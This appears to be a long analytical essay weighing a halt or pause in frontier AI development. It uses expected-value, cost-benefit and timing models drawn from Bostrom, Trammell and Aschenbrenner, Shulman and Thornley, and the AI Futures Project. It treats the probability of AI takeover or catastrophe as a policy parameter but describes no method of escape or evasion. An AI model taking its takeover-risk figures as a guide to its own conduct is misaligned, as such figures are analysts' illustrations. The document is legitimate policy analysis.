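2⁵ × 1.5⁵ ≈ 243 times

as much effective computing power as when they stopped. Once the halt ended, they could use all of it at once. Without a halt they might have reached the same point after the same five years, but with several generations of models along the way from which to learn what goes wrong.

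The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and proposes that countries arrange to destroy each other's chips if an agreement breaks down. A limit on chip production would deal with the problem earlier. The stockpile might also grow more slowly than in the example, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. But they would still need some chips to serve customers of existing models, and those chips can often be used to train new models later.

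Countries that had not prepared for a halt might have to shut down most of their advanced chips temporarily, because they would have no other way to reassure each other that training had stopped. This would also shut down many existing AI systems, making the halt far more expensive than one that left them in use. The AI Futures Project recommends that countries develop equipment in advance to let inspectors confirm that a data centre is running models, not training them.

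Governments have so far shown limited interest in a pause. On 8 December, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry called for a global framework based on "broad consensus" to keep AI under control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). In her reported remarks, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause. President Trump has rejected calls for one because he thinks it would give China an edge. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

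### Existing models and other threats

Even if every country kept to an agreement, people could still misuse existing AI systems for cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons. They would also find new ways to use those systems, so the danger could grow without any new models. In the running example, suppose the world still faces a probability h of catastrophe after a halt. The halt is then worth 100(1 − h), and the break-even probability rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + 2h/3, or about 37% if h is 5%.

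Stronger AI might also have protected people from other dangers. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats combined, and tends to raise it if AI is comparatively safe.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. The pandemic figure averages about 0.033 percentage points a year. Even if stronger AI would have removed that whole danger on arrival, a ten-year delay would add only about 0.33 points of pandemic risk. On Ord's numbers, the delay would reduce total risk if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.7%. If other threats were included, the delay would have to reduce AI risk by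 more. But stronger AI could also make pandemics easier to engineer, in which case a smaller reduction would be enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a more general argument against standing still. They begin with the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, and assume that it depends only on the level of technology. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability that civilisation survives is

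e^(−X).

Suppose a dangerous period lasts forty years, has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, and is followed by complete safety. The cumulative hazard is 40 × 0.005 = 0.2, so the probability of survival is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last twenty years and the probability of survival would be 90%.

Suppose people stop at an earlier level of technology where the hazard rate is only 0.1% a year. For the first two centuries their cumulative risk is below 0.2, so stopping looks safer than going through the forty-year period at the original speed. But their probability of survival falls to 37% after 1,000 years and keeps falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about returning to 1924. The world may have been safer then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

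The argument needs a reason to expect that the future will be safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in wealth. Richer societies have more to lose and can more easily afford precautions. In one version of their model the hazard rate is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

where A is the highest consumption that technology makes possible and x is the share of it that people choose to consume, with β greater than α. Take α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose that technology doubles A. If people keep their consumption unchanged and give up all the extra for safety, x falls by half and the hazard rate becomes 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what it was. Technology can therefore make the world safer indirectly, even if every advance is dangerous in itself. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

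This is a good reason to doubt the running example's assumption that a world with today's AI is perfectly safe. It is a weaker argument against halting frontier AI, for two reasons the paper acknowledges.

The argument that going faster reduces risk concerns state hazard, the risk that builds up over time, while most fears about loss of control concern step hazard, the risk of taking each dangerous step. Going faster does not reduce the number of dangerous steps, but stopping avoids the remaining ones.

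The other is that the result applies when all technologies speed up or slow down together, and a halt would stop only one of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time however fast the dangerous technology grows, so slower growth is always better. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is now the level of the dangerous technology and t is time. If A stays at 1 forever, the cumulative risk is 1 and the probability of survival is 37%. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the probability of survival falls to 14%. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, catastrophe is certain.

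A halt to frontier AI development would probably fall between these cases. Vaccine research, AI safety work and economic growth would continue, but without help from stronger AI.

### Can the US make the risk small by itself?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how far the US can reduce the risk without China. Amodei, who rejects a halt, believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland notes that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in his November essay, and infers that he thinks a domestic slowdown is probably enough.

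Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period Amodei wants written into law would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

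Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. But Mowshowitz doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for systems much stronger than today's. Amodei's confidence depends heavily on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and he gives no figure for that.

Purely as an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that strict US regulation could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% at full speed to about 40%, while keeping the US ahead of China. With those risks, full speed in the running example is worth 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, and strict regulation is worth 150 × 0.6 = 90. A halt that no rival breaks is worth 100.

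If a rival might carry on at full speed, and its success is worth 110 to us, its AI has an expected value of 110 × 0.25 = 27.5. A US halt is then worth

(1 − q) × 100 + q × 27.5 = 100 − 72.5q,

which is more than 90 only if q is below about 14%. Someone who believes these alarming figures should therefore still prefer pacing to a permanent US halt, unless a rival is very unlikely to continue. With an effective international agreement, q could be low enough for a halt to win. If Amodei is right and pacing can bring the risk down to 2%, pacing is worth 147 and beats even a perfect halt.

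In December, the two positions moved closer together. Amodei wrote that the US should join a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China, but should not pause alone. He thinks such a pause is very unlikely, "but we should try". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he considers a general slowdown more realistic, with democracies introducing controls, including export measures that hold China back, and China limiting its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party.

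They still disagree about who should move first. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. If the US had a lead of about a year, a six-month pause that ended without a deal would use up about half of it.

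## Do future generations or extreme losses settle the question?

Most of the break-even figures so far count only the people alive today. Some philosophers think this leaves out nearly everything at stake, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Some economists worry that a large enough loss could outweigh everything else even if it is very unlikely. If either argument is correct, the exact probability of catastrophe hardly matters.

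### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument about future lives comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He takes an impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future. With very advanced technology, people could settle other star systems. In one of his cautious estimates, the galaxies around ours contain 10¹³ stars, each of which could support 10 billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for 100 years, every year of delay means 10²¹ fewer lives.

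This sounds like a reason to hurry, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Suppose the future lasts T years and each year is worth the same. A delay of d years loses d/T of the total value, and lowering the probability of extinction by Δp gains Δp of it. The two are equal when

d = Δp × T.

If T is a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. A ten-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by one in 100 million.

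The argument doesn't depend on settling other stars. The table shows how much a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, depending on which people are counted.

| Who counts | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People alive today, if success would prevent every death | 0.75 |
| People alive today, if success would prevent 2 million deaths a year | 0.024 |
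| Everyone in the next 1,000 years | 0.1 |
| Everyone in the next million years | 0.0001 |
| Everyone in the next billion years | 0.0000001 |

The figures that include future people are too high, because they treat the year spent waiting as worthless.

However, waiting also prolongs other dangers that stronger AI might remove, and this matters much more than the lost time. On Ord's guess, the risk from engineered pandemics averages 0.033 percentage points a year. If stronger AI would have removed that risk, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by at least as much to be worthwhile. That reduction is over 300,000 times the figure in the table's last row. Even someone who counts every future life therefore has to compare the risk of advancing with the risk of waiting.

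The impersonal view also treats a pause very differently from a permanent halt. Timing doesn't matter in the running example, so a pause that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9% raises the value of continuing afterwards from 135 to 136.5, with no loss from the delay. A permanent halt is worth only 100. If people need stronger AI to settle the stars, a permanent halt looks even worse, because 10 billion people on Earth are a tiny fraction of 10²³. The break-even probability, 1 − S/A, would then be almost 100%. Someone who accepts this view should be willing to wait a very long time to make AI safer, but should take almost any risk rather than never build it, so they would consider it a disaster if a pause became permanent.

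### Counting only people who already exist

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and finds that people should often accept a high risk of extinction, up to 97% in his simplest model. This differs from the impersonal conclusion mostly because of the ethics. On an impersonal view, a success that arrives fifty years late is nearly as good as one today, but the delay matters much more on a person-affecting view because most people now alive would miss the success.

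Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. If they don't wait, they harm nobody, because the child they have would otherwise not exist. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, by Elliott Thornley, philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to such views. A growing number now accept that the couple may choose either child, and others have developed person-affecting views that avoid this conclusion. Thornley argues that a related dilemma remains.

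The problem applies to AI because a decision to halt or continue would change whom people meet and when they have children. After a century or so, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to that decision. On a narrow person-affecting view, the decision could leave them all much poorer without harming any of them.

Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. In the online discussion of his paper, he called it a possible part of "a more plausible complex view" and defended working out what follows from one ethical view at a time.

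### Do existing people care about posterity?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and in the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has left for later.

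That wish could change the result a lot. Another commenter asked what would happen if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Nobody alive would lose any years of life, so Bostrom's calculation would count no loss, yet almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on today's citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave debts to later generations. Governments do favour the present, but they can still care whether future generations exist.

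A third commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. This modest concern for posterity moved the best launch date from 8 months away to 11 years away, given a 20% risk at the start and safety research that lowers the risk by 10% a year. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

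Nobody knows how strong that concern is. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey that asked whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. Only 23% of respondents thought so at first. The share rose to 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. An analyst could therefore get a very different figure for how much people care by asking a slightly different question.

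Bostrom's approach also had support from one commenter, who argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. The commenter added that if 10²³ potential people each count fully, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison. This is a serious objection to using only the impersonal view. The same commenter conceded that the case for speed depends largely on the risk from AI being low, although Bostrom's simplest model does not require low risk.

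### Who gains from speed?

Bostrom argues that the case for speed is stronger under prioritarianism, the ethical view that gives extra weight to people who are badly off, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

Suppose a launch has a 40% risk of killing everyone and, if it succeeds, adds twenty years to every life. An old person with nine years left would then have 0.6 × 29 = 17.4 expected years, a gain of 8.4. A child with seventy years left would have 0.6 × 90 = 54, a loss of 16. If both people's years count equally, the launch does more harm than good. If the old person's years count double, the gain becomes 16.8 and the launch is just worthwhile.

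The result depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. On this view, children have the stronger claim, and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects it because people may see little value in extra years only when they expect to be ill and lonely. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

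The poor also gain only if they can get the treatments. One commenter asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The world's average remaining life would rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be about 0.001%. If 1% of humanity got the treatments, the average would rise from 40 years to 53.6 and the break-even risk would be 25%, but the other 99% would bear that risk of death without any benefit.

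### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that asking every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He also rejects the idea that experts may overrule people's stated wishes on the grounds that what they truly want can be worked out from their life expectancy.

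Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the risk so clearly outweighs the benefit that the example shows little about consent. A better test of consent would be a car in which one passenger is dying and needs to reach a hospital. The other passengers could still reasonably object if the driver jumped without asking them.

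A majority vote would not fully solve the problem. Half of the world's population is younger than about 31, so a young majority could vote for a delay that the old and sick would not survive. A majority could also vote to take a risk that could kill the people who voted against it. Future people cannot vote at all. Häggström's demand is most convincing as a rule about who may decide. A few companies have no authority to take this risk for everyone else, whichever choice turns out to be better.

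Replying to a related objection from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the options to inform it. He expects the real decision about AI to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate". He also accepted that people might quote his paper as general support for speed, despite its caveats.

### Outcomes worse than death

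Bostrom's models compare long lives, ordinary lives and death. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that AI could also lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under a few people whom the AI obeys. Others doubted that rulers would need human servants once machines did everything better. Cousin_it replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, which has nothing to do with economics.

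If the average value of a catastrophe in the running example is L instead of 0, the break-even probability becomes

p = 50 ÷ (150 − L).

Suppose nine catastrophes in ten are worth 0 and the tenth is worth −1,500. Then L is −150, and the break-even probability falls from 33% to 17%. But a halt could also end badly, for example if governments built a permanent dictatorship to enforce it. If a halt has a 2% chance of an outcome worth −1,500, its value drops from 100 to 68 and the break-even probability rises to 27%.

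### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis justify a halt?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They propose a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that the package would lower the probability of one occurring in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

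Because the world population is below 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

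The 0.1-point figure is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that match the available evidence about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their preferred estimate is 0.5 points.

They don't extend the argument to a halt. They say that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would impose burdens such as slowing down dangerous technologies, for example by paying researchers large salaries to do something else. They think voters would reject such a policy, partly because very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures.

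We can still use their method to evaluate a halt. Suppose a ten-year halt lowers US growth by 0.34 percentage points a year, the middle estimate of what stronger models would add. Output would be 0.34% lower in the first year, 0.68% lower in the second, and so on. The total loss over ten years would be 18.7% of one year's output, or about $5.6 trillion. Suppose stronger AI would also prevent 2 million deaths a year worldwide, about 80,000 of them American. Valued at $7 million each, the American deaths over ten years would add another $5.6 trillion to the cost of the halt.

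Before discounting, lowering the risk of a global catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $12.7 trillion to Americans. The halt therefore has to lower the decade's risk by about

$11.2 trillion ÷ $12.7 trillion ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

On the same basis, the $400 billion package needs to lower it by only 0.03 points. If AI would raise growth to 10% a year, offsetting the lost output alone would require a reduction of about 16 points.

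Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a halt, but only if the risk is substantial and the halt removes enough of it. Suppose someone estimates the ten-year risk from AI at 5% and thinks a halt would remove a fifth of that. The reduction is 1 percentage point, which is just enough to justify the halt at the middle estimate of growth. With an estimated risk of 0.1%, a halt could not be justified this way even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

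Cheaper measures also weaken the case for a halt. If safety research first cut the 5% risk to 2.5%, a halt that removed a fifth of the remaining risk would reduce it by only 0.5 percentage points and would no longer be worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about pandemics, where each safeguard leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

They would include concern for posterity by counting what citizens are willing to pay for it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. The halt in the example costs about $3,400 per American per year, so an amount that small would hardly affect the result.

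### Can the expected loss be infinite?

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, described a case in which cost-benefit analysis breaks down. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, combines an assumption about probabilities with one about preferences.

The probabilities have a fat tail, meaning that they fall slowly as outcomes get worse. Deaths in wars have a fat tail because one war can kill many times as many people as most others combined, while human height has a thin tail because nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Weitzman argued that when people have little data about extreme outcomes, they should assign them fat-tailed probabilities.

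He also assumed that each further loss of consumption hurts more than the one before, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones's formula for the value of a year of life, 7 − 1/c, has this property. The value is 6 at today's consumption and 5 if consumption halves. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some disaster, and each further halving of consumption is half as likely as the last.

| Consumption | Loss | Probability | Loss × probability |
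|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of today's | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.25% | 0.0075 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.125% | 0.00875 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 0.0625% | 0.009375 |

Every further row adds almost 0.01, and the rows never end, so the expected loss is infinite. That implies society should be willing to give up almost everything it has now for slightly more protection against the worst outcomes. If each row were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the expected loss would be finite.

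William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Its assumption about preferences implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even the smallest chance of losing all consumption. People do not behave like that, since they drive cars and their governments spend very little on protecting the Earth from asteroids.

A limit on the loss makes the total finite. In Jones's formula death is worth 0, so if no outcome is worse than death, nobody can lose more than the 6 that a year of life is worth today. Halving consumption still adds 0.005 to the expected loss, and quartering it adds 0.0075. All the worse outcomes together have a probability of 0.25% and now count as a loss of 6 each, which adds 0.015. The expected loss is therefore 0.0275, less than half a percent of the value of a year of life. Weitzman accepted that there must be some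 limit, but pointed out that nobody knows what it is when all of civilisation is at stake, and that the result can depend heavily on the limit chosen.

The theorem adds little to the case for halting AI development. Human extinction is a single outcome, so its expected loss is its probability multiplied by the value of what people would lose. Counting future generations makes that value much larger, but still finite. The theorem would matter more if AI could lead to outcomes worse than death, with no limit to how bad they could get. Even then, it wouldn't favour a halt that also carried a small chance of such outcomes, because both options would have an infinite expected loss and couldn't be meaningfully compared.

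### Tiny probabilities

A finite loss can still dominate a decision if it is large enough. Suppose the Earth could support a billion people for a billion years. With lives of 100 years, that makes

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives.

Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). A government that followed this reasoning would let a million people die for a reduction in risk far too small to measure. Häggström, who is very worried about extinction from AI, wrote in 2016 that he was uneasy about politicians taking the claim literally.

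The same reasoning can also count against a halt. Suppose a halt lowers the probability of extinction from AI by one in a million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, this saves 10 billion lives in expectation. But suppose it also raises the probability of a permanent dictatorship, as bad as extinction, by two in a million. The halt then does net harm equivalent to losing 10 billion lives. Nobody can tell one in a million from two in a million for events like these, so the calculation cannot show which option is better. Bostrom lists several other unlikely ways a pause could end in disaster, including a conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating.

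The same problem arises when someone is unsure about ethics. A person who is only 1% confident in the impersonal view, on which future people count fully, could multiply 10¹⁶ lives by 1% and get 10¹⁴, about 12,000 times the number of people alive. That view would then decide the question, even though the person is 99% confident it is wrong. Bostrom prefers to imagine a "moral parliament", in which each ethical view has a share of influence. If the shares match the person's confidence in each view, a view with 1% of the seats cannot outvote the rest just because the stakes would be higher if it were true.

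Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because healthy middle-aged men ignored their chance of dying within a day, which was roughly that high. But a developer could divide a large risk into small ones. If each of 1,000 training runs had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing catastrophe, a developer using Buffon's rule would ignore the risk every time, though together the runs would carry a risk of about 1%. A cutoff therefore has to apply to the total risk over the whole course of development.

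### Where these arguments matter for AI

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far too high to raise the problem of tiny probabilities. About 41,000 people die on US roads each year, so an American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in a crash over 78 years. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause near-extinction by 2100 was 0.38% over the same length of time. Few people think it fanatical for governments to regulate cars, roads and drivers to reduce a risk of that size.

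Tiny probabilities do matter for people who put the total risk at one in a million, and for measures that would barely change the risk. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining might postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, multiplying the reduction by 10¹⁶ lives makes the delay look enormously valuable, but a side effect that raised the probability by as little could cancel the benefit.

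Counting future generations changes the answer when a delay would lower the risk, but by too little to benefit people alive today overall. If successful AI would prevent every death, a year's delay must lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points to save as many present lives as are lost by waiting. A reduction of 0.5 points falls short of that, but it is easily worthwhile on the impersonal view, which also counts future lives, unless other threats add nearly as much risk during the year. A delay that lowers the risk by 2 points a year is worthwhile on either view, so supporting it doesn't require settling the value of future lives. If a delay doesn't lower the risk at all, neither view supports it, however many future lives are at stake.

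## How long should a pause last?

A pause gives researchers time to make AI safer, but each further year usually achieves less than the one before. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year, a 20% probability of catastrophe falls by 4 percentage points in the first year and by only 0.8 in the eighth. Meanwhile, people keep dying of diseases that stronger AI might cure. At some point another year of waiting does more harm than good, and the pause should end.

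### When to stop waiting

Bostrom finds that point with a simple model. People can launch superintelligence whenever they choose. A success ends nearly all deaths, and a failure kills everyone. The model needs three quantities:

- P is the probability that a launch would fail. It starts at P₀.
- k is the speed of safety progress. After t years, the risk has fallen to P₀ × e^(−kt).
- m is the share of people who die each year without superintelligence.

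One more year of waiting lowers the risk of failure by about kP. It also means that a share m of the population dies before the launch. Those people lose only a chance of being saved, because the launch would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as kP is greater than m(1 − P), and the pause should end when

P/(1 − P) = m/k.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and m is 2.5% a year, Bostrom's figure.

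- If k is 5% a year, m/k is 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 33%. The risk is already lower than that, so there should be no pause.
- If k is 30%, the pause should end when the risk reaches 7.7%. That takes ln(0.20/0.077)/0.30 ≈ 3.2 years.
- If k is 200%, it should end at 1.2%, which takes about 1.4 years. A continuous rate of 200% means that the risk falls by 86% in a year.

The pause is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, because its length depends on both how far the risk has to fall and how fast it falls. When research is slow, waiting achieves so little that people should accept even a high risk at once. When research is fast, the risk has to fall much further, but it falls quickly. In this example, no pause is worthwhile if k is below 10%, and the longest pause comes when k is just under 30%.

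About 0.75% of people die each year, so a death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short pause. The table repeats the calculation with the lower rate. The last column is for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. It replaces deaths from disease with Ord's guess at the risk from engineered pandemics, about 0.033% a year, and assumes that stronger AI would remove that risk.

| Speed of safety progress (k) | Pause if m is 2.5% | Pause if m is 0.75% | Pause if only extinction counts |
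|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | None | 8.5 years | 68 years |
| 30% a year | 3.2 years | 7.0 years | 17 years |
| 200% a year | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |

Assuming a constant death rate therefore makes Bostrom's recommended pauses too short, especially when research is slow. The 8.5 years in the middle column is slightly too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as people aged during the pause. When only extinction counts, the slowest research gives the longest of the three pauses, because even a small reduction in risk justifies another year of pausing.

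The running example gives a similar pattern once it includes time. Suppose that today's AI yields 2 a year for fifty years, stronger AI yields 3, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 10%. A pause of d years is then worth

2d + 3 × (50 − d) × (1 − P),

where P is the risk at the end of the pause. Continuing immediately is worth 135. If k is 30%, the best pause lasts 4.9 years and raises the value to 142. If k is 200%, 1.7 years is enough to raise it to about 148. If k is 5%, the best pause lasts nine months and adds almost nothing.

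### How the starting risk and preferences change the length

Bostrom calculated the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. He expresses progress as the percentage of the remaining risk that research removes each year. The table gives some of his results, calculated without discounting.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
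|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

In the timing condition, the level of risk at which people should launch depends only on m and k, so the starting risk affects only how long they should wait. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes 9.4 years if it starts at 50% and 15.9 years if it starts at 99%.

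Two people who disagree about today's risk could therefore agree on a condition for ending a pause, provided they agree on how fast research is reducing the risk and how to measure the remaining risk. Many people would still reject a launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone. Such a launch is acceptable in Bostrom's model because the calculation includes only people who already exist, and survivors get 1,400 more years of life on average.

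Discounting makes the best pause longer. A rate of 3% a year reduces the value of the centuries after a successful launch much more than the value of the next few decades. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, this discounting lowers the risk level at which people should launch from about 19% to about 15%.

| Assumptions, with research removing 10% of the risk a year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
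|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, and life after success twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra year of life worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

If life would be better after a successful launch, that is a reason to hurry. If it would be good enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want that life soon. People who value each extra year of life less than the one before are more cautious, because a failed launch would take away the years they value most.

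How much people discount the future matters most when safety progress is very slow. In Bostrom's tables, if the starting risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, people who don't discount should launch immediately, while people who discount at 3% should wait 29 years. Going from no discounting to 3% makes almost no difference when research removes at least half of the risk each year.

### A short pause near the end

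So far k has been constant, but safety research may be much more productive at some times than others. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

One of his scenarios divides the time after the system is built into four phases. For each phase, the table adds the risk at which people should stop waiting, calculated from the simple timing condition with a death rate of 2.5%.

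| Phase | Length | Risk removed, per year | Stop waiting if the risk is below | Risk at the end, from a start of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tests on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 14% |
| Further fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 33% | 8% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | 55% | Keeps falling slowly |

With a starting risk of 20%, people should wait through the first two phases, because the risk stays above the threshold at which waiting stops being worthwhile. When the third phase begins, the risk is 10%, far below that phase's threshold of 33%, so they should end the pause, after 1.3 years, and launch. A starting risk of 5% justifies a pause of only 0.3 years. Bostrom's fuller model gives the same two lengths, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80%. The best time to end a pause is often when research slows down.

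Under the model, it can also be best to speed up development before pausing, which supporters of a pause may not like. Suppose the dangerous system is five years away and research before then removes 5% or 10% of the risk a year. If the risk is 20% today, Bostrom finds that people should build the system at once if they can, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk is 80% today, speeding up is no longer beneficial.

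The AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late, because going too fast is riskier then and more capable AI systems could help with alignment and governance. The group says fixed limits on computing power for research would instead produce most of their delay at lower levels of capability.

Bostrom chose the speeds of his phases to illustrate the idea, and nobody knows whether the burst of progress will happen. A late pause also works only if people can stop at the right moment. Companies lead their rivals by a few months at most, so a single company could not wait 1.3 years without falling behind. The AI Futures Project notes that a government that plans to act later may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has reached the critical milestone until AI has passed it. An earlier slowdown would also give officials practice.

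Bostrom warns that if an early pause has no visible results, people may be less willing to pause later. He also thinks the length of a pause depends on who imposes it. A pause by a leading company ends when competitors catch up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

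Keeping a powerful system while researchers study it is also dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Bostrom includes some of this danger by doubling the death rate after the system arrives, in case near-superintelligent AI makes the world less stable. In the scenario above, the pause for a starting risk of 20% then shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine instead reduced the death rate almost to zero before the launch, the pause for a starting risk of 80% would grow from 6.3 years to 18 years.

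### A pause that delays growth

The main downside of waiting is deaths in Bostrom's models and usually lost growth in economic models. In Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), society chooses how long to run a risky AI but cannot first spend time making it safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds that option.

In Houlden's version, the AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year it runs. Without it, the economy grows by 2% a year. A six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%.

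The pause improves welfare only if γ is low, meaning that people keep gaining a good deal from extra consumption as they get richer. Even then, either the discount rate must be low or the pause must achieve the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. Where the pause doesn't improve welfare, it lowers that value by up to about 0.4%.

Jones's original rule helps explain why γ matters so much. With 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society would run the AI for about 80 years if γ is 1, but only about five if γ is 2. Lowering the yearly risk to 0.9% would reduce the total probability of extinction by almost 4 percentage points in the first case and by about half a point in the second. A pause can therefore remove little risk if society plans to use the AI only briefly.

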